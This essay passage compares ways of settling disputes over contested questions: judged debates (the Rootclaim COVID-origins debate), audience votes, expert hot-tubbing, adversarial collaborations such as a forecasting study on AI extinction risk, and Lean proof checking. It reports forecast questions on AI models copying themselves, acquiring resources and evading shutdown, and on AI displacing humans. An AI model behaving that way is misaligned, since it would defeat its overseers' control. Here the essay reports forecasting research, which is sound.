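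The debate had three rounds, on the early cases, the virus's genes, and how to combine the evidence. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, argued the genetics for Wilf's side. The sides shared their slides ten days before each round. The judges sent written questions, and the sides answered the judges and each other two days before the session. Each video session began with long opening arguments, and then the debaters answered questions from the judges and each other for up to three hours. The sessions lasted about 15 hours in total.

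This format let the judges follow a claim through several replies, each of which narrowed the question. Wilf cited a man with no link to the market who had reportedly fallen ill on 8 December 2019, three days before the first confirmed case at the market. Miller answered that the man had gone to hospital on the 8th for dental treatment and caught COVID on the 16th. Wilf replied that this correction came only from an anonymous interview, and that whoever infected the man could still have been ill before the first market case.

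Wilf also cited 92 possible cases from before the market outbreak, which Miller said investigators had ruled out. *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, a later post by Alexander, quotes the World Health Organization's report, which largely supports Miller but is more cautious. A clinical review rejected all 92 cases, and the blood tests that could be done were negative. But those tests came more than a year later, when antibodies might have faded, so according to the report they couldn't exclude earlier infections. An opponent has to know a source well to notice an overstatement like this.

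On the genetics, Deigin pointed to a short stretch of the virus that helps it infect human airway cells and that no known close relative has. In 2018 the Wuhan laboratory and American partners had applied for a grant to add such features to bat viruses. Miller replied that the application had failed, that under the proposal the American partners would have done the engineering, and that the laboratory had no virus close enough to start from. He also argued that an engineer would have chosen a simpler and better design. Deigin thought the laboratory could have had unpublished viruses, and that researchers might have chosen an odd design on purpose.

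Both judges found for Miller. Van Treuren explained his decision in about 10,000 words and Stansifer in about 30,000, so Wilf could see which arguments had failed and why. Each also calculated a probability, though neither relied on it much. Stansifer doubted that the calculation was appropriate, but said he included one because it seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's at length. Van Treuren also weighed the evidence intuitively, and was relieved when the two methods agreed.

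### The loser's complaint about probabilities

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, blamed his defeat partly on how the judges combined the two sides' probability estimates. He had avoided extreme probabilities because any argument may contain a mistake, while Miller had used them freely. Wilf said that when the judges couldn't decide who was right about a piece of evidence, they ended up with some average of the two estimates, which favoured whoever had exaggerated more.

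Two estimates from the debate illustrate the problem. Miller said that if the virus had leaked, the chance that the first known case would be a market vendor was only 1 in 10,000, because about 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market. Wilf put the chance that the unusual genetic feature had evolved naturally at 1 in 20, and said he could have argued for 1 in a million.

Suppose a judge starts at even odds and has only these two pieces of evidence. Each side says its own evidence favours its theory by the stated factor and the other side's evidence is worthless, a factor of 1. The judge can't tell who is right, so for each piece of evidence she takes the geometric mean of the two sides' factors, which is the square root of their product. Miller's evidence then counts for √10,000, or 100, and Wilf's for √20, or about 4.5. Dividing 100 by 4.5 gives odds of about 22 to 1 for the market.

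| Factor Miller claims for his evidence | Factor Wilf claims for his | The judge's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 96% for the market |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 91% for the laboratory |
| 20 | 20 | 50% for each |

The evidence is the same in every row, so a judge who averages like this rewards boldness. Wilf was also right that a mistake in the argument can matter more than the number it produces. Suppose Miller's reasoning about the market has a 5% chance of being wrong, perhaps because crowded markets are where outbreaks tend to get noticed, and that in that case the chance of a first case there is 1 in 10. The overall chance is then:

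0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/10 ≈ 0.005

That is about 1 in 200, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

It is less clear that Wilf lost the debate because of this, since both judges said their verdicts didn't rest on the calculations. Miller's most extreme figure, a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10²⁵ that he got by multiplying some twenty steps together, was a joke mocking Rootclaim. Alexander had first described it as only partly a joke, and apologised for that in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. Alexander also repeated the calculation after discussing the market with Wilf, cutting its weight from 10,000 to 500, and still got 95% for an animal origin. Wilf (2024) wasn't satisfied with this either, and replied in *COVID origins debate* that Alexander seemed not to have had enough time to understand Rootclaim's analysis fully.

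Future hearings can reduce the problem by making both sides state their probabilities in the same way. Each side would give one figure that assumes its argument is sound and another that allows for error, and would name the most likely error. The judges should say before the hearing how they will combine the figures. Wilf said he hadn't realised that the judges would do such calculations.

Even in a well-run hearing, the result depends partly on the advocates' skill and preparation. Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller knew much more about COVID's origins and had spent far more time on them. Miller had slides ready for almost every challenge and remembered the details of many studies. Wilf afterwards asked for future debates to be in writing, with more chances to hear what the judges were thinking. Both changes would help the slower speaker, but they wouldn't help much if one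 side had prepared better. When opponents have unequal money or time, the organisers could pay for research on both sides.

Like the judges, a group of experienced forecasters favoured an animal origin, which they gave a 75% chance, and a survey of 168 scientists found the same preference overall. This is some evidence that the judges weren't eccentric, but the forecasters weren't independent of the debate, since they had listed it among their most interesting sources. Nobody can check the verdict, because nobody knows for certain how the pandemic began. New evidence also appeared after the debate. Drafts of the 2018 grant application suggested that the Wuhan laboratory might have done more of the work than the final version implied, though Miller denied that this work could have produced the virus.

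The debate persuaded some onlookers. Alexander went from about even odds to 90% for an animal origin. A betting market on who would win the debate began at about 70% for Wilf and moved towards Miller as the videos came out. Another market, on whether the virus had leaked, fell only from about 70% to 60%. Some bettors in that second market probably hadn't watched, and others may have decided that Miller was the better debater without thinking he was right. Wilf paid the bet but became more confident in his theory than he was at the start.

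### When the audience votes

Public debates often leave the verdict to the audience. In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held one in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The audience supported the motion by 67% to 33% before the debate and by 64% to 36% afterwards. The series awards victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still supported the motion.

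One would expect a three-point swing if the two sides had been equally persuasive. Suppose 9% of each camp changed their minds. About six points would move from the larger camp to the smaller one, and three would move back. This way of scoring favours the side that starts with less support, because it has more people to win over.

The totals also don't show how many people changed their minds. Perhaps 3% of the audience switched to LeCun and Mitchell and nobody switched away, or perhaps 23% switched to them and 20% switched away. Organisers could find out by linking each person's two votes, but a LeCun supporter could still create a swing by voting for the motion beforehand and against it afterwards.

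The result was even harder to interpret because the motion, like Bengio's later warning about catastrophic harm, gave no probability. A debater could persuade someone to lower their estimate of the chance of extinction from 50% to 1%, and that person might still vote for the motion. Asking the audience for a probability before and after the debate would detect that shift, and asking again a month later would show whether it lasted. The result would still describe only a few thousand ticket-holders in Toronto, who are not a representative sample of the public or of experts.

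### Alexander and Pinker argue about how to argue

In September 2026 Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker (2026) replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that the dangers of AI are real but that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. He declined the debate because he considered it a spectator sport, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report based on an article in The Decoder. He thought a live debate would be confrontational and a poor way to find the truth, and invited Alexander to answer his arguments in writing.

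Alexander agreed in his reply that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one for a different reason. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI had been dishonourable, and wanted to read Pinker's words to him on a stage and watch him try to defend them. He then answered Pinker's arguments in writing anyway.

The two agreed on the weaknesses of live debate but disagreed about whether there was a good reason to hold one. Alexander's reason has some merit, because few readers notice when an author ignores an awkward question, whereas the silence is obvious on a stage. But a moderator of a written exchange can get much of the same benefit by keeping a public list of questions each side has yet to answer.

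Writing also made it easier to use track records. Pinker had argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep increasing until machines have far more of it than people. Alexander replied with dated statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which, he says, Pinker doubted that language models would get much better. One example from the 2022 argument was a puzzle about adding one trophy to two others. The models of the time got it wrong, but GPT-4 later solved such puzzles. Readers can look up the statements and decide whether Alexander has represented them fairly. IT之家 reports that Pinker has conceded that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

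That concession doesn't settle their disagreement about extinction, because Pinker also argues that stories about AI wiping out humanity confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. On his view, a model could become far more capable without any such desire. He worries instead about bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that nobody has properly constrained. Alexander puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 20%. They would have taken opposite sides on a motion like Munk's, although neither thinks extinction is the most likely outcome. They could more usefully debate what evidence would show that a system had acquired goals its developers didn't intend.

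Pinker (2026) continued the exchange in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long article published on 23 November that returned to intelligence, altruism and the difference between AI safety and AI doom. Neither man had proposed a judge, so readers have to decide who argued better. AI would be a good subject for a judged debate, though. Alexander noted after the COVID debate that such debates need a question on which many intelligent people are still undecided, because someone still undecided about whether the Earth is flat would make a strange judge.

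### What ordinary courts leave out

Courts already have judges, rules of evidence and the power to make people testify, but they consider a scientific question only as far as the answer helps them decide whether somebody broke the law or a promise. That is one reason to consider a new kind of court for AI.

The judgment in *Musk v. OpenAI*, which came to trial in California in 2026, couldn't have settled the argument about AI risk, whoever won. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and gave it money, accused it of abandoning the charitable purpose of his gifts. The danger of AI was part of the background, since OpenAI's founders had said they wanted to develop the technology safely. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited what witnesses could say about the risks. A court can decide what the founders promised without deciding how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and days of evidence on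 that question could have distracted from the claims in the case.

A lawsuit over an actual injury would get closer to the scientific dispute. If a company sued a developer whose agents had broken into its servers, the court might have to decide what the agents could do and what the developer should have expected. But the parties could settle before the court ruled, and any ruling would concern one model and one incident. Courts are also poorly suited to judging harms that haven't happened, which include most of the severe harms in dispute.

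### Questioning the experts together

Courts have nevertheless found a useful way to handle experts who disagree. In a traditional trial, each side's expert testifies separately, perhaps days apart, and answers questions from lawyers who want to help or discredit them. By the time the second expert replies to the first, the judge may have forgotten the details. Australian courts and tribunals pioneered concurrent expert evidence, or "hot-tubbing", in which the experts testify together, and English courts later adopted it.

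In the usual procedure, the experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement listing what they agree on, what they disagree on and why. The judge uses the list of disagreements as the agenda for the hearing. The experts sit together, and on each point the judge asks them in turn to explain their view. They can comment on each other's answers and question each other directly. The lawyers also ask questions, but they no longer control the whole discussion.

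A joint statement from the experts would suit the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Under cross-examination, each expert could keep repeating the score that suited their side, and a judge might suspect that one of them was lying. A joint statement would explain before the hearing that the scores came from different harnesses, and the judge could use the hearing to ask which harness was closer to the way customers use the model. If the experts disagreed because neither had data on customer use, they could say so, and the judge would know what evidence to request.

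Experts are also less likely to exaggerate when a colleague who knows the subject is sitting beside them and can object at once. In the COVID debate, a neutral expert on antibodies could have told the judges in a minute how far to trust a blood test taken a year after an infection.

The method has weaknesses. A confident expert can dominate a hesitant one, so the judge has to give each of them time. The judge must also prepare well enough to lead a technical conversation. Experts who share a profession may agree on an assumption that an outsider would challenge, and once it is in the joint statement, nobody at the hearing has much reason to question it. In a dispute about AI risk, two machine-learning researchers might agree on how a model behaves but both be wrong about how hospitals or banks would respond to an attack. The parties could guard against this by letting each side add an expert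 from another field and publishing the joint statement before the hearing so that outsiders can object.

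## Having the opponents do the research together

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views design the research, carry it out and publish it together. This can suit a party that distrusts referees, because nobody outside the dispute has to declare a winner. Experts who write a joint statement for a court, by contrast, still argue over evidence somebody else collected, and a judge decides between them.

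### The 2001 protocol

The first explicit adversarial collaboration appears to date from 1988, according to *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026). The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had obtained very different results on whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. They designed new experiments together, with a colleague as go-between, and traced much of the difference to the instructions they had given participants. When assigning a goal, Latham had explained the reasons for it and Erez had not.

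In 2001 Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published a protocol for such projects, along with a trial of it on Kahneman's Linda problem. People read that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice, and many then judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig blamed the wording, and thought people would stop making the mistake if asked how many of 100 such women fit each description. Mellers served as arbiter.

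Under the protocol, the two sides agree on the design of a first study and say which results would change their minds, at least somewhat. They also say how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter records all this so that nobody can misremember it later. People often think of new explanations once they have seen a result they dislike, so both sides assume that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another experiment.

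The arbiter is a colleague whom both sides trust. She coordinates the work, settles disagreements about procedure and controls the data. If one side refuses to go on, she may publish with the other side alone and describe what happened, so neither side can suppress an unwelcome result by quitting. Otherwise all participants are authors. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions. Each side adds its own discussion of whatever is still in dispute, within a length they agreed beforehand. If the sides disagree about where to publish, the arbiter decides.

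In the trial, asking about frequencies didn't remove the mistake by itself. It disappeared with Hertwig's preferred wordings, but only when the experimenters also removed unrelated items from the list of descriptions. Kahneman and Hertwig agreed on what had happened in the experiments, but they interpreted it differently and said so in the paper.

A later collaboration made more progress. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported that everyday happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000 a year, and in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising. With Mellers mediating, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the newer data and found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth of people. Each had been partly right, and they published the results together in 2023.

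### Disputes that no experiment can settle

Many arguments about AI risk concern systems that nobody has built, so no experiment can test them directly. In July 2026, the philosopher McQueen and the physicist Müller proposed a template for disputes like these. An advocate defends a theory, argument or policy proposal, and a critic attacks it.

1. They identify the theory's weak points and try to agree on what would answer a criticism and what would show that the theory needs revision.
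2. The critic writes the strongest version of the theory in the critic's own words and practises defending it, while the advocate corrects mistakes.
3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that they apply to that version.
4. The advocate answers using only ideas from work already published in the theory's defence. They repeat steps 3 and 4 as often as necessary.
5. One of them concedes something. The critic may concede that the theory survives unrevised, thanks to an argument that is new and not obvious. Or the advocate may concede that it needs revision or new ideas.

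If the two sides can answer every objection with familiar arguments, the collaboration hasn't succeeded yet and there is nothing to publish. It can succeed even if the advocate keeps the theory and the critic still doubts it. The two sides can work with or without a neutral mediator.

The template came out of two projects in which McQueen and Müller swapped roles. In one, Müller criticised a theory linking consciousness to quantum physics that McQueen had developed with the philosopher David Chalmers. With a mediator's help, they built a minimal test case, which showed that the theory needed a surprising number of extra terms. The other project is the subject of McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*. Müller holds that reality consists of first-person states and that the physical world emerges from them. McQueen, who thinks the physical world is fundamental, restated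 this theory, then attacked its framework and its answer to a puzzle about what an observer should expect in a universe so large that random fluctuations produce copies of her. They write that the objections led to new developments in the theory, and leave readers to decide whether the theory now answers those objections.

These projects are weak evidence that the template works, because the people who proposed it derived it from these projects and judged the projects' success themselves. Both permitted outcomes also lead to a publication, which gives both sides a reason to call a familiar argument new. Still, the template would suit the argument that a sufficiently capable AI would seek power whatever its goals. A sceptic would have to defend that argument to a believer's satisfaction before attacking it. If the believer then conceded that the argument needed another premise, readers would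 learn more than they do from most exchanges of essays.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the best-documented adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). In the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the sceptics had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%.

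The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept the world's population below one million or its economy below $1 trillion a year.

Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks they also had a one-to-one video call with an opponent, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

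The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to the political attention AI received after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

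Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason. At the end of the study, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the other side's own. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' list left out the first argument on the concerned side's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

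The study also challenged the sceptics' views more than those of the concerned group. Before it began, the sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this century the most important in history. Most of them also attended question sessions with risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British research agency and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no comparable preparation in sceptical arguments for the concerned group. The sceptics' firmness is therefore better evidence than the concerned group's.

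A party that distrusted Open Philanthropy could have objected to its funding, to its staff suggesting some of the participants and the reading, and to the plan to have a panel of its researchers decide whether AI had caused any catastrophe. The objection to the panel matters little in practice, because no panel could meet after an extinction.

### What a crux is worth

The participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into forecasting questions and asked participants to spend ten minutes on each. It also asked them to spend about an hour on each of four questions, some of which overlapped with the 33. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes and how likely a catastrophe would be in that case. The institute then calculated how likely they should think a catastrophe would be if the answer was no.

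One measure of a crux is how much its answer would reduce a single person's uncertainty, on average. The institute calls this the value of information, and its published examples fit the following formula, in which p is the person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe:

uncertainty = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

value of information = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and disappears at 0% and 100%. One sceptic, Eve (all names are aliases), put the risk at 3%. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's data page, she gave a 15% chance to a cybersecurity breach that killed or injured at least 100 people before 2030. She would have stayed at 3% if it happened, so learning the answer to that question would not have reduced her uncertainty about the risk.

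Imaginary participant Alice puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Learning that this will happen would raise her risk estimate to 28%, and learning that it won't would lower it to 15.7%. By the formula, knowing the answer would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, about as much as the best questions did for the typical concerned participant.

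The other measure, the value of discrimination, is how much an answer would narrow the gap between two people. The best crux by this measure was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". Blake, a sceptic, gave this a 15% chance, and Yael, from the concerned side, gave it 31.5%.

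| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in points | Gap on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.135 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 1.603 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.923 |

To average the last two rows, the institute needs one probability of a yes for the pair. It takes the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, or 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then:

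0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

So the answer should narrow the gap by about one point out of 22.7, or a little under 5%. The institute reports 5.35% because it uses a logarithmic scale, on which the difference between 0.1% and 0.2% counts for more than it does in points. If p and q are the two estimates, the log scale used in the table is:

gap = (p − q) × ln(odds of p ÷ odds of q)

The expected gap on this scale is 1.074, about 5.3% below the current gap of 1.135. Some version of this question was the best available crux for about 40% of the 121 possible pairs of opponents.

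A yes would widen the gap between Blake and Yael, since both would worry more but Yael's estimate would rise much further. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which years pass without such a finding and Yael worries less. It also depends on their disagreeing about how likely a yes is. If both had given it the same probability, their average gap in points wouldn't have changed.

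A perfect crux is therefore an event whose implications for the risk both sides agree on but whose likelihood they dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and lower them to below 1% if it didn't. Alice thinks the chance of that growth is 1%, and Bob thinks it is 44%. Waiting to see whether it happens would remove over 99% of their disagreement.

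The real participants found nothing like that. Each side's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned trusted five named researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The median sceptic would have ignored the alignment researchers. Learning the answer to the question about those researchers would be expected to widen the median pair's gap by about 10%.

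These figures are fragile because they depend on people predicting their own reactions. In a ten-minute exercise, the median concerned participant said they would put the risk at 37% after two AI incidents with rising death tolls. When the institute asked for an hour's thought on a similar question, the median was 17%. Several concerned participants had also expected new policies to change their estimates little, but some of them later lowered their estimates because of policy news.

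### Why the estimates hardly moved

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a one-in-five chance of soon putting it at 1%, because the average of her possible future estimates would then be at least 0.2%. With such a low starting estimate, she should expect most evidence to change it little. Eight weeks of discussion also produced few new facts about AI.

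The two sides also placed the burden of proof differently. One concerned participant, Teshi, observed that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. People can therefore agree about how uncertain each step is and still reach very different conclusions. Given five independent steps with a 50% chance each, the chance of catastrophe is about 3% if catastrophe needs all five, and about 97% if survival does.

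Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about who should bear the burden of proof. One thought it fell on the concerned side, because that side predicts a break with everything that has happened so far. Another added that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and took the failure to persuade good forecasters as a strong sign that the argument for AI risk is too weak. The failure is weaker evidence than this reader supposed, because the institute chose these sceptics partly for already putting the risk below 1%. But the concerned side can't dismiss it entirely, since it had eight weeks and its own reading list to persuade them.

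Different expectations about timing account for another part of the gap. Both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic didn't expect this until 2450. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that would still need people.

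The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes human life very poor.

| When a bad outcome happens | Median sceptic | Median concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Over a thousand years, the two sides' forecasts are only ten percentage points apart, which means that many sceptics were not complacent. One of them wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk. The two sides may still disagree widely about extinction, because the question also covered milder outcomes, and nobody has a track record of forecasting over such periods.

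*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account in *Risk Analysis*, considers the tournament and the collaboration together. It reports the same pattern, in which long-term estimates hardly moved and differences shrank over longer periods.

Since 2025 the institute has also been asking several hundred experts and superforecasters about AI through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The early rounds showed few differences between the two groups on nearer-term questions, although experts tended to expect faster progress where they did differ. The division in the 2023 study is therefore probably due in part to how the institute picked the participants, and not simply to a difference between forecasters and AI experts. But the panel doesn't make opponents work together, so it can't show whether a longer collaboration would have changed their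 minds.

### What the study produced anyway

The study found that settling some popular arguments would change few minds. The median participant on each side would not have changed their mind if American economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required testing before deployment. Opponents who want to settle the argument about extinction could stop spending time on these questions.

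It also separated disputes about whether an event will happen from disputes about what it would mean. Participants disagreed sharply about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, and they also disagreed about what such growth would imply. Ten said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. Two of these people might easily settle a bet on growth and learn nothing about risk from it.

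Finally, the study produced a set of dated predictions. Anyone can check most of them in 2030, which will give both sides a longer track record.

### Common ground between two forecasts

In April 2025 two groups published widely read and very different accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, was a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued that its effects would take decades to spread because organisations adapt slowly.

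That November, authors from both groups published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, roughly a system that can do nearly everything people can. They also agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, but that its effects would not be normal if it did arrive soon. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. None of them thought researchers had solved alignment, and all wanted more transparency from developers and more expertise in government.

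According to the essay, both sides expected models to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon, and thought the same models might still fail at mundane tasks. Neither a record score, which might seem to support *AI 2027*, nor a chatbot's silly mistake, which might seem to support *AI as Normal Technology*, is therefore evidence for one side over the other.

The two sides would learn more from what happens when AI does much of the work of AI research. If progress then speeds up several times over, that would favour Kokotajlo and his colleagues. If it stays on its earlier trend because experiments, data or computing power hold it back, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor. They would also learn something from how quickly hospitals, banks and other cautious organisations hand over whole jobs to AI, although adoption could be slow even if progress inside a laboratory were very rapid.

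The arrival of strong AGI is close to the perfect crux described above, because the authors agree on what it would mean but disagree about how likely it is to happen soon. In the essay they stated their common ground but did not test their disagreement. To test it, they would need to choose a measure of research progress, set a threshold and a date, and each state a probability.

### When the method fits, and when it fails

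Joint research suits a party that rejects every referee but is still open to unexpected results. A party that helped design a test will find it hard to call the test rigged. Opponents can work together even when the meaning of a key word is disputed. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) brought together political psychologists who disagreed about how ideology relates to rigid beliefs. They measured rigidity by how poorly people updated their beliefs on evidence, and tested three rival hypotheses on 6,181 Americans.

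The arbiter in the 2001 protocol may still be a problem, since she controls the data and can publish without one of the parties. Opponents who can't agree on an arbiter could each keep a full copy of the data, put their predictions in a public archive, and agree that either may publish if the other withdraws. This keeps the penalty for withdrawing, but nobody can break a deadlock over the study's design.

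Who takes part also matters. The 2023 participants expected to learn more from someone on their own side changing their mind than from an opponent doing so. A respected sceptic who concedes may therefore persuade other sceptics more than a neutral panel's verdict would, but someone they barely know will only lose standing by conceding.

The method can't start unless both sides agree to take part. A side that loses little by waiting has no reason to hurry, and a campaigner may not want to lend a company credibility by working with it. If one side publicly invites the other on reasonable terms, there will at least be a record of any refusal.

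If one side has far more resources than the other, a collaboration can end up as an endorsement of that side's position. Suppose a developer has unlimited use of its own model and a staff of engineers, while its critic has a few free evenings. The developer can privately try a hundred versions of a test and propose the one it likes best, and the critic's name on the paper will make the result look balanced. The critic needs the same access to the model, a record of earlier runs and paid help. The Forecasting Research Institute paid its participants by the hour, so taking part at least didn't depend on who could afford to work for free.

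Some disagreements are not about evidence. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper, sorts the premises of AI-risk arguments in a popular podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Joint research can test the factual premises and some of the causal ones, but it can't settle the moral ones.

Opponents can also agree on the data but disagree about how to interpret them. In the COGITATE project, supporters of two leading theories of consciousness helped design experiments on which their theories made different predictions. The first results, published in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories. Most supporters of each theory kept it and argued that the failed predictions were less damaging than they appeared.

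The same could happen with the METR question. James, one of the sceptics, said beforehand that a yes might not alarm him, because the models might barely have the three abilities and might never use them outside a test. He may be right, but the two sides should deal with his reservation before the test. His opponents could ask him how well a model would have to replicate itself, and under what conditions, for him to raise his estimate, and then write his answer into the question.

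## Using proofs and tests that anyone can check

Joint research only works if the opponents will deal with each other. For some claims they don't have to, because each side can run the same check on its own computer and get the same result. A critic who distrusts a developer can still test the developer's proof. But every such method requires trust in something or someone, and the parties should know exactly what or whom they are trusting before they rely on it.

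### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, so everyone else depends on the few specialists who can. In the programming language Lean, an author instead writes out a statement and its proof in enough detail for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. The kernel starts from a few axioms (basic assumptions that nearly all mathematicians accept), applies fixed rules for deriving one line from another, and rejects the proof if any line doesn't follow. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof, and whatever the author stood to gain. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that the kernel has already checked.

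An author can still cheat or make a mistake. The command "sorry" makes Lean accept a missing step, and an author can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part of the problem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking, each stricter than the one before.

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| See whether Lean marks the theorem as proved | Missing steps in this proof, and honest bugs in the tools that wrote it |
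| List the axioms the theorem depends on | Gaps in earlier results that the proof uses, and extra assumptions |
| Run the stored proof through the kernel again | Code that slipped an unchecked theorem past the kernel |
| Build the proof in isolation, compare it with a separately written statement and run other checkers | Deliberately deceptive code, a doctored statement, or a bug in one checker |

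The manual recommends the last level for high-risk cases. It treats any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious.

After the strictest check, a sceptic still has to trust that Lean's logic is consistent, that the comparison tool and the isolation work, and that the checkers don't all share a bug. Lean has had bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one from summer 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of a famous conjecture, though it gives no details. Programmers have written separate kernels in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. The sceptic also has to trust whoever wrote the statement being proved.

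### Checking that it is the right theorem

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its name suggests. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated formula and name it after the Riemann Hypothesis, or redefine ordinary arithmetic so that a trivial statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

Honest people run into the same problem. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved problem 124 from a list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem had been open for more than 30 years, and a proof checker confirmed the solution. According to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, then pointed out that there were two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Terence Tao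 explained that Erdős had left out a condition in two of the three papers that discuss the problem, and that without this condition the answer follows from a known result. The valid proof was therefore poor evidence that AI could solve hard open problems.

A person therefore has to read the statement, which is far less work than reading the proof. Mathlib's version of the Riemann Hypothesis takes only a couple of lines. In ordinary notation it is:

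for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The exceptions are easy to get wrong. The function is zero at every negative even number, so the statement would be false without the first exception. It has no finite value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so the definition excludes that point. A careful reader would also check how Mathlib defines ζ, since a different function with the same name would give a different theorem.

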